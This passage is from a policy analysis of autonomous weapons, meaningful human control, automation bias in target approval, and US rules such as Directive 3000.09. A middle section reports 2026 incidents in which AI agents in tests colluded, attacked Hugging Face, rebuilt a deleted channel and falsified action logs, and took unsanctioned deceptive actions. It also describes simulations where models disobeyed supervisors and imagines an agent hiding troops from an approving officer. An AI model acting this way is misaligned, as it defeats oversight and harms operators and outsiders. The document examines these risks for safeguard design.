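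The model is least suited to armed forces in this respect, because it makes obedience depend on the machine's assessment of its operator. The machine might rate a tired operator with a poor video link much as it would rate the toddler. A commander needs the veto to work even when the operator is wrong, or at least when the machine calculates that he is. This is a further argument for a switch in the firing circuit that the software cannot affect.

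### What would have to go wrong

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people can lose some control to systems far less capable than a superintelligence, even when no machine gains the control they lose. A commander who cannot recall a drone after launch has lost some control, even if the drone is simple.

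Software can also harm its own side just by having the wrong goal. The runway drone described earlier could do this without a plan for dealing with its crew, who could still have stopped it. Hamilton's drone is more dangerous because it defeats the people trying to stop it. That can happen only if four premises are all true.

| Premise | Trackers and classifiers in today's drones | General AI agents that help plan and assign strikes |
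|---|---|---|
| The software can plan broadly enough to find a way around a veto | No | Increasingly, at least in computer tasks |
| Its goal diverges from its orders | Only in a narrow sense, such as a badly chosen target profile | Possible, especially if it pursues a score |
| It has authority over weapons | Yes, over the drone it steers | Depends on whether people really check its proposals |
| The safeguards fail | Often, if nobody can reach the drone after launch | Depends on monitoring and on separate checks at the weapon |

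The first premise is clearly false for today's trackers. The software in a "last mile" drone, like a classifier that picks out propane tanks, has no concept of a pilot, a radio link or an order, so it cannot plan to attack any of them. Either could hit friendly troops through a recognition error, but neither could identify its operator as an obstacle. The last two premises often hold, however, because the software alone controls a live warhead in the final seconds, when nobody may be able to call it off.

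A general AI agent, by contrast, is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It can write a plan, notice an obstacle and look for a way around it, but it mostly lacks authority over weapons. The Pentagon says that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The danger in Hamilton's story would become real if a military force put such an agent in control of weapons.

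The Pentagon's plan for a network of battle-management agents is one sign of movement in that direction. Fujimoto and Benz point out that defence contractors already sell command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones. They expect the most capable general models to be built into such tools, because the contractors have also formed partnerships with leading AI companies.

An agent could also gain authority without anyone deciding to give it any. If it proposed 300 strikes in an hour and one officer had to approve them all, he would have 12 seconds for each. Hawley's work on Patriot suggests that the officer would soon stop questioning proposals that were nearly always right. The agent would then in practice be choosing the targets, even though the officer formally kept a veto.

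Fujimoto and Benz also describe two sets of simulations that bear on the second premise. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play military and political leaders. All five tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and reported that models sometimes disobeyed their supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes, and that better reasoning did not solve the problem.

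The second study is closer to Hamilton's story than anything the Air Force admits running. But its models controlled no weapons, and a model may treat a simulated war as fiction in which dramatic events are expected. Ignoring a supervisor is also easier than preventing the supervisor from intervening. The simulations show that an instruction in a model's prompt is a weak safeguard, but they are poor evidence of how often a model would disobey in a real command post.

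### AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

The evidence became stronger in the summer of 2026, when AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised and affected real organisations, though none of the agents controlled weapons.

In the larger case, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks in July, some of which were unintentionally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behavior for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

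The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get passing marks on tasks they couldn't solve. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale.

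OpenAI had trouble stopping the cooperation. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the company deleted the agents' shared message board and revoked their credentials, but the agents found another way to set one up and carried on. This resembles the second half of Hamilton's story, in which the drone takes another route when one is closed off. The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that the agents also got into a cluster of OpenAI's own computers and exposed some internal data. This part of the incident comes closest to a system turning on its operators, because it harmed the company running the agents.

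*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, describes a smaller case. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive them. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. The most serious attempts failed, partly because a person reviewing one agent's work refused to approve it, and AISI found no resulting harm.

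AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not previously seemed necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible. That mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also exceeded their limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

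Both accounts have limits. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which concentrated on one week of an incident that lasted about two months. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI, including one of the models involved in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might not have noticed if it had lied to them. These limits make the details less certain, especially the agents' reasons, but cast little doubt on the attack itself, which OpenAI acknowledges.

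Experts disagree about how much the incidents reveal. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the Hugging Face case felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, told the magazine that AI companies have a huge financial incentive to prevent this behaviour and still haven't managed to.

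Mitchell is right that people chose the tasks and the conditions. But nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face or deceive strangers, and METR found that agents had recognised the attack as out of scope. An army should also take little reassurance from her objection, since it would be asking its agents to plan attacks too.

### What carries over to weapons

The most relevant finding for weapons is that agents recognised a limit and crossed it anyway. Better cameras and more reliable friend-or-foe identification would not help against an agent that knew where its own side's troops were but put its target list ahead of their safety.

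Impossible tasks are also common in war. Suppose a commander tells an agent to arrange to destroy every rocket launcher in a valley by dawn, and forbids strikes near friendly patrols. Two launchers stand beside a patrol, so the agent cannot follow both orders. A well-behaved agent would report the conflict, but one that behaved like the agents in OpenAI's test might leave the patrol out of its summary for the approving officer. The officer would then approve the strike, and soldiers on his own side would die even though the agent had not disobeyed a veto.

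An agent could get its commander to approve a strike he did not intend by giving him a misleading report. This is more plausible than a drone hunting down its operator, because it requires nothing more than the report. It also undermines the off-switch model's assumption that the person understands what he is allowing, since an officer who sees only the agent's summary cannot judge the strike itself.

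A second agent may be an unreliable check on the first one's proposals. METR found that hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately ended up cooperating, and two copies of one model may share the same faults. A simple program that compares each target with the known positions of friendly troops would probably be a better check, provided that neither agent can alter the program or its position data.

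Other features of the incidents apply less well to weapons. The agents worked on computer networks, where they could easily make many attempts, whereas a missile can be fired only once and people usually have to load it first. AISI also reports that none of its agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's own systems. Above all, nobody has shown that these agents would kill people on their own side to finish a task. AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 came from one unusual test and is not an estimate of the chance that a military agent will misbehave.

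The most capable models also need far more computing power than a small drone can carry. An agent built on such a model would therefore normally have to send orders to the drone over a link, and the force could check the orders or cut the link. Authentication would not stop an agent that has permission to assign strikes, just as it does not stop a human insider, whether or not someone had planted a hidden loyalty in the agent. The drone or its launcher would need its own limits that the agent's orders could not change, such as areas where it will not arm.

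Monitoring could catch some misbehaviour before an order reaches a weapon. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the 2026 incidents was that nobody was monitoring the agents. AISI's agents began exceeding their limits on 25 July. The institute noticed on 28 July, when a general security alarm went off, and stopped every run within an hour. That was quick for computer security, but a drone can reach its target in minutes, so an army would have to check an agent's orders before the weapon received them.

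## What counts as meaningful human control

Governments broadly agree that people should keep control over how weapons select and attack targets, but they disagree about what counts as control. A sailor who switches a gun to automatic, a soldier who sends a drone to search a valley and an officer who approves a computer's list of targets each have some control. Which of them has enough depends on which of the main standards is applied.

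### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had promised that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had published a doctrine note about drones that search an area for a type of target. The ministry thought it "only a small technical step" from there to a drone that fired based on data from its own sensors. It thought this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the laws of war, and expected AI capable of this in less than 15 years, by 2026.

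Article 36 thought the ministry had misunderstood the law. An attack is illegal if the civilian harm a commander expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. No formula gives the tipping point, so someone has to make a moral judgement. Article 36 also saw that the minister's promise excluded very little, because a person always sets some limits before a weapon starts its mission. It therefore added the word "meaningful" and listed three requirements:

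- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason the system has suggested a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon.
- Action: a person does something deliberate to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

Article 36 applied these to each "individual attack". One attack may include several targets, but control is no longer meaningful once a weapon makes several attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

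Other people soon dropped the words about individual attacks. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out that the shorter phrase could mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. For example, a crew that can switch Phalanx on and off controls the weapon, but the crew doesn't decide on each attack when Phalanx is in automatic mode.

### Three accounts of control

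The ICRC bases its account on the laws of war, which require a person to judge whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon, that person has to judge before switching it on. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that began at activation, and expects the user to have assessed every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active. Nobody could do this for a weapon that roams for hours looking for anything that resembles a fighter.

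ICRC (2022) proposes restricting the weapon until the task becomes possible. It would limit the types of target, how long, how widely and how often the weapon can strike, and the situations in which a force uses it, for example by allowing it only where there are no civilians. People must also be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. The targets should be military "by nature", like a missile or a warship, because their legal status is unlikely to change between activation and strike. By contrast, a lorry may be a lawful target only while it carries ammunition, and a soldier can surrender or be wounded within seconds.

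The ICRC would forbid autonomous weapons that target people. It would also forbid what ICRC (2026) calls unpredictable weapons, whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The ICRC thinks this group would probably include weapons that keep learning after an attack has begun, because their users could not sufficiently predict the effects.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from the philosophy of moral responsibility. They argue that a person can be "in the loop" without being in control, for example if the task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". They propose two conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

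Tracking means that the system responds to the facts and to the human reasons that matter. The test, which they adapt from the philosopher Robert Nozick, asks what the system would do if things were different. For a weapon it comes to roughly this:

- If the target were hostile and there were no reason to spare it, the weapon would attack.
- If the target were friendly, or there were a reason to spare it, the weapon would not attack.

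A good test score does not prove that a system meets both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It seemed to work well, but most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. The software was detecting the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

The reasons could belong to designers or lawmakers rather than the operator, so a weapon that refused an operator's unlawful order could still be under meaningful human control.

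Tracing means that responsibility for what the system does leads back to at least one person who understands it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink and drive. Similarly, an officer who cannot stop a drone in flight may be responsible for having launched it, if the officer knew what it could do. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes the purpose of meaningful human control as avoiding "responsibility gaps", cases in which no moral agent is responsible for an outcome.

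These two conditions allow a weapon to be autonomous, but they rule out one that nobody involved understands, no matter how many people approve its strikes, and one that usually picks the right targets by relying on the wrong clue.

The United States avoids the word "control". The Department of Defense wants commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this requires people to be involved more broadly in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually, and that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the mission. Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, preferred "control" because she found "judgment" more passive.

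By itself, the American standard forbids only weapons whose design leaves no room for suitable human judgement, and officials decide what is suitable. The standard is therefore easy to apply to weapons as different as a ship's gun and an infantry drone, but it is hard for an outsider to say that a particular weapon fails it.

### The same weapons under each account

The table applies each account to three arrangements. The verdicts are interpretations, since none of the accounts comes with a list of approved weapons.

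| Case | ICRC's limits | Tracking and tracing | American standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-defence gun in automatic mode | Allowed if it fires only at missiles and similar objects, no civilians are at risk and the crew can stop it | Doubtful, unless people keep friendly aircraft out of its way | Allowed |
| Drone that selects its own target after jamming | Forbidden in most forms | Depends on what it can recognise and what its commander understood | Possible, with approval from senior officials |
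| Person approving machine-nominated targets within seconds | Outside the limits, because a person decides | Fails if approval has become a reflex | Probably allowed |

The ICRC cites close-in guns as an example of armed forces already restricting autonomous weapons sensibly, partly because their crews can cancel an attack. But a crew seldom has time to cancel a shot at a fast missile, so nearly all the protection comes from limiting what the gun can target. Those limits are looser than they appear. Phalanx, one such gun, selects targets only by speed and course, which a friendly jet can share, and does not check whether the object is actually a missile.

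Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would judge the people and procedures along with the gun, and they accept a reasonable threshold of reliability. A crew that keeps friendly aircraft out of the gun's line of fire might therefore meet the tracking condition even though the gun alone does not. The Patriot launch that killed Lieutenant White is harder to defend because the tactical director gave the order without realising that it would fire a missile. Responsibility would have to trace back to whoever designed the controls or trained him.

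A drone that loses its link and searches for tanks in an area without civilians meets most of the ICRC's limits, but nobody can supervise it or switch it off. The limits do not apply if the drone only continues to a tank its pilot has already picked. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) treat such drones separately from fully autonomous ones and from software that nominates targets. They argue that an objection to one kind of system may not hold for another.

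The officer who approves targets within seconds shows why that separation matters. The ICRC does not count a tool that suggests targets as an autonomous weapon if a person makes the decision, so the officer must obey the ordinary laws of war, but the special limits on autonomous weapons don't apply. Yet this officer may exercise less judgement than the crew of an automatic gun, who decided in advance that the sky was clear. Article 36 (2015) recognised this problem early and insisted that control must be more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

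### Whether supervisors really supervise

Every account of meaningful human control relies at some point on a person noticing that the machine is wrong. But people can tend to trust a machine more than they should, which psychologists call "automation bias", or to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which they call "algorithm aversion".

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most of these rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could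 change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the suggestion was right and whether participants were told that its source was thoroughly tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, Horowitz and Kahn estimated, after adjusting for other differences, that people with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time, those with some background 25%, and those with the most 16%. People seem to become more willing to follow AI when they know a little about it, then more selective as they learn more.

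Some participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so a high switching rate does not by itself show bias. Participants also had good reason to accept help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. The experiment is better evidence about who follows AI advice than about how often a trained operator would let a bad strike go ahead.

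In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin came closer to that question by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier survey who had also been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These figures include trials in which the AI was right; when it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

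Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, though they accept they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%. The difference between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, but the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar.

Both groups also seemed to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably exaggerates their distrust, because the count seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 trials in total, close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues report.

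Real supervisors may well do worse than the cadets. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's, while an officer approving a list sees the machine's answer first. The survey took about 12 minutes, not a whole shift. The AI was wrong about half the time, whereas a weapon in service is usually right, and a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation errors with an aid that is constantly accurate. This fits Hawley's experience with Patriot crews. The experiments also did not test the most typical failure of a person on the loop, which is doing nothing because no alarm has sounded.

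One remedy would be to have officers record their own identification before they see the software's suggestion. This would take longer, and forces usually buy the software for speed.

Overruling a machine can be as deadly as obeying it. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

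### Brief approvals in Gaza

The best-known claim that human approval became a formality concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that it was a man. The officers said this continued even though the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

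Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds is probably incorrect, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to how much confidence its commanders were willing to accept. But they mention this only in passing and do not examine the evidence themselves.

The two explanations are compatible. If commanders decide that a certain error rate is acceptable, their analysts have little reason to spend longer on each name, and a short check may be what the policy requires. Records of when analysts opened and approved each file could show how long they took, but none are public. There is serious testimony that some approvals were very brief, but no reliable count of them.

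The remedy depends on whether analysts trust the software too much or their commanders have set the standard of proof too low. Training might help in the first case but would do little in the second. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction, warning that procedures could direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

The American military also faces pressure to approve targets quickly. Its Maven Smart System, which helps staff find and choose targets, let 20 people match the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, American commanders reportedly used it to get information in minutes that once took hours or days. If the number of targets grows a hundredfold and the number of officers does not, each officer has far less time for each target.

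### The argument over approving each attack

Some scholars, including the philosopher Peter Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, hold that control is meaningful only if a person decides on each attack shortly before it happens. The practical objection is that much of a mass attack would hit the base before anyone could approve the defensive shots.

Human approval also needs a working communications link, which an enemy can jam. If only one side waits for approval, the other may strike first and kill soldiers on the side that waited.

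A more principled objection is that a commander who chooses the type of target, the area, the time and the weapon has already made most of the important decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Roorda's argument that NATO's ordinary procedures for planning attacks can preserve meaningful control of autonomous weapons. Artillery crews do not seek separate approval for each shell in a barrage. The ICRC's account is partly consistent with this objection, since it places the human decision at activation.

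Defenders of approval reply first that somebody has to answer for a death. The ICRC asks who would explain why an autonomous weapon had struck a civilian bus. When Ramos's platoon fired on the wrong position, he told his commander at once that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. A commander who launches a drone could say the same, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise. Blaming someone who lacked these would be unfair, and a prosecution would probably fail.

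Another reply is that the facts change after the commander gives the order. An artillery barrage lasts minutes and lands roughly where the crew aimed it, but a drone that searches for hours may find a friendly patrol, an ambulance or a surrendering enemy where there was nothing before.

People also sometimes hold back when a machine would not. Ramos describes a child crouching by a road who might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that software can compare the image with patterns it has learned but cannot judge what the child means to do. The ICRC adds that a swarm unable to recognise surrender or injury could leave no survivors, which might break the rule against refusing to take prisoners. Defenders of autonomy can answer that human restraint is unreliable, and the *Vincennes* is a good example.

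The argument from speed is convincing for missile defence, but not for every attack. A force striking a bridge or a parked aircraft usually chooses when to act, so a person can take a few minutes to check the target. The argument from jamming is strongest for drones at the front, but even there a pilot can often approve the target before the link fails, which is how last-mile guidance works. Jamming is therefore a better reason to let a drone finish an attack than to let it choose a new target. The claim that adversaries will not wait is convincing only where seconds decide the outcome.

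Approval is also a much weaker safeguard when the approver takes two seconds and relies on the machine's own summary. A sensible rule would require approval where the approver has time and independent information, and would instead set tight limits on target, area and duration where the approver has neither. This would be stricter than the American standard and more workable than requiring approval in every case.

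### What the standard does for the force itself

The debate over meaningful human control has mainly been about protecting civilians and assigning blame, and hardly anyone in it set out to protect the weapon's own crew. The ICRC gives the protection of civilians as its first reason for regulating autonomous weapons, and the law it interprets defines an attack as violence "against the adversary".

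In 2003, Patriot air-defence systems shot down friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, even though their use satisfied most of the ICRC's limits on autonomous weapons. They were being used against missiles, which are military by nature, over a war zone and under human supervision. Keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians can still leave them near friendly troops, who are often concentrated in places that civilians avoid. A commander could add a rule against using these weapons near friendly forces, but a base-defence gun could never comply because the forces it protects are always nearby.

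The tracking condition works better here. Patriot's description of a radar-homing missile was so broad that a Tornado coming in to land matched it, so the system would have reported a missile whether or not there was one. Asking before deployment what the weapon would do if the target were friendly could have exposed this flaw. That question is useful to any force, even one that doesn't accept the philosophical theory behind it.

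None of the accounts offers much defence against an adversary. Supervising a distant weapon and switching it off both depend on a communications link that the enemy may exploit. A person who approves each strike can stop a false order that arrives at the console, unless the enemy has also falsified what the screen shows. A weapon that an enemy has taken over no longer responds to the right people's reasons, so it fails the tracking condition, but recognising that failure does not help its operators regain control.

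These standards do least to address misuse by insiders or commanders. An officer who sends drones against a loyal barracks may know exactly what they will hit, start the attack deliberately and be easy to identify afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals. Requiring approval for each attack would help only if the plotter did not control the approvers.

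The standards fit much better when software departs from its commander's intent. The ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons would exclude a system whose goals nobody could explain, and the tracking condition would exclude one that recognised friendly troops and attacked them anyway. But these faults are hard to detect in advance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were exceeding their task, and an agent like that might pass every test in which following its orders also raised its score.

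Approval of each strike could then be the last barrier, but only if the approver sees more than the agent's own summary. The information Article 36 requires would have to include a source the agent cannot edit, such as a separate camera feed or a friendly patrol's own report of its position.

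## National rules on who may authorise and supervise autonomous weapons

American rules on autonomous weapons mostly determine who has to approve a weapon and what evidence they need. The main rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. When the department reissued it in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office was responsible for it, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Other military powers publish much less, so their statements are easier to compare than their practices.

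### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The department first issued the directive in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive was meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". This general standard is vague, but some of the accompanying duties are specific.

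A weapon must complete each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request operator input before continuing. A drone that has lost its radio link can't request input, so it would have to break off. The controls must show operators which actions they need to take and which the system will take by itself. Patriot's controls probably would not have met this requirement in 2003, when the order that readied a launcher also fired it if the battery was in automatic mode.

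The directive also covers outsiders who tamper with a weapon. The 2012 version addressed loss of control to unauthorised parties, while the 2023 version refers to their "interfering with the operation of the system". The newer wording is broader because someone can interfere with a drone without controlling it, for example by sending it a false position. Designers must match the protection to the harm that interference could cause.

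The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons gives no figure for acceptable risk. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to set minimum thresholds, so readers can't tell from it whether a weapon that hit one friendly aircraft in 10,000 would pass.

Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and the service that owns it must keep monitoring it afterwards. The 2023 version of the directive requires tests of whether a weapon's AI is robust, but leaves the methods to other offices. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore only half right in stating that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI.

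### Which weapons need approval from senior officials

Unless an exemption applies, a weapon with an autonomous mode needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before it enters service, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

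The first approval depends largely on designs and plans. Officials check that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. By the second approval, they expect completed tests, trained operators, a full legal review and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

An approval covers only what the officials examined, so a weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission or intended targets change substantially. A software update that let the LUCAS attack drone choose its own targets would therefore need both approvals.

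The table applies these rules to several kinds of weapon. The verdicts are interpretations of the directive, not decisions by the department.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | No | A crew supervises it, and it defends a staffed ship against missiles |
| Interceptor drones that protect a base from another site | No, if an operator can stop them | The exemption includes defence over a network |
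| Guard gun that fires at intruders by itself | Yes | The exemptions cover only equipment as targets, not people |
| Jammer that chooses which drones to jam | No | It applies non-lethal force to equipment |
| Drone that continues to a target its pilot has picked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Drone that searches a valley for any tank of one model | Yes | It is autonomous and is not defending anything |

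The exemption for defensive guns is reasonable, because they shoot at machines that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. But these are also the weapons closest to friendly troops, and the exemption depends on what a weapon is meant to hit. Patriot would have qualified in 2003 because a crew supervised it and it was defending against missiles, yet it hit two crewed jets by mistake.

Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's standards for testing and human judgement, and officials should record why the exemption applies. A senior review might not have saved the airmen, because exercises had already exposed Patriot's problems with identification friend or foe (IFF) and nobody had fixed them.

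The 2023 revision widened the exemption, which had covered only staffed bases and crewed platforms. It now also covers supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, and weapons located away from the base they protect. Allowing that distance removes a safeguard, because a crew several kilometres from its weapon can't quickly reach it to cut the power.

If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the testing rules. Congress has considered requiring the secretary to report any waiver to its defence committees within 30 days. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary of the provision, each report would give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last.

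The public learns almost nothing about individual reviews. In September 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore can't tell how often officials refuse a weapon, if they ever do.

### The targeting doctrine and the overdue update

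The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 anticipates AI that starts actions under human monitoring. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine also warns the military against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-assisted decisions but does not provide any. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area.

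The doctrine does not authorise any weapon, and the directive still applies. If software that starts an action can also select and engage a target, the weapon needs senior approval or an exemption. Software that only adds targets to a list is harder to classify. If the department adopted CSIS's proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, more of this software could need senior review.

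In NSPM-11, his memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the directive updated by 3 September and reviewed every year after that. The department does not appear to have published an update, so the public cannot tell what has changed. It could have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine, and the memorandum also provides for a classified annex. The defence committees in Congress should know of any change, because a law passed in 2023 requires the secretary to tell them within 30 days.

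The memorandum gives some idea of what the update might contain. The White House wants AI systems to be "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon with a person on the loop could meet this definition even if that person did not approve each attack. The definition does not specify how fast the correction has to work, which often matters most with a gun that fires within seconds.

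The memorandum also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach. In a letter to the department, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting software. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the danger to American troops.

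### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 aims to bring counter-drone weapons into service faster. A departmental announcement, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. It says that officials must now treat delay as an operational risk, and that:

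- An official who refuses a request has to give the reasons in writing to a joint task force.
- If an official does not act within 30 days, the applicant notifies the secretary's office.
- Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need.
- The services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

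Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" in November, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported.

The case for speed is strong because bases under drone attack cannot wait years for protection. But many counter-drone weapons are exempt from senior review, so the approvals that Hegseth is accelerating may be the main ones these weapons get. Officials must also justify refusals, but the announcement mentions no such duty for approvals, which gives them a reason to approve doubtful cases.

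Reusing an old safety review makes sense when the new site resembles the old one. A gun that is safe at a remote desert post could be dangerous beside a runway where friendly aircraft land all day. A careful official would treat a move between two such sites as a material change. The memorandum does not change the rules on when troops may fire, and it does not authorise anyone to compromise safety.

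### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth also wants to put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had created a post to manage unmanned systems across the department. On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command and set up a team, Project Agincourt, to prepare it.

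Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memorandum of 30 November sets the timetable for the command. The team was to send guidance to the armed forces by 4 December and discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin limited operations by 1 October 2027.

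Sources disagree on whether Congress has to act before the president can create the command. Vincent reports that Congress must authorise a new combatant command by law. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create it under an existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. President Trump re-established US Space Command this way in 2019.

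The National Law Review is probably right about creating the headquarters. Congress would still have a large say, because the Senate must confirm a four-star commander, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need new legislation. Under the November memorandum, if Congress does not act, the secretary would delegate whatever powers he already has.

Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence authorisation bill for 2027 would provide for a similar command with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests. According to the National Law Review, only the Senate's version contained the provision, and it was uncertain whether the final act would include it. The team was still planning for no legislation at the end of November.

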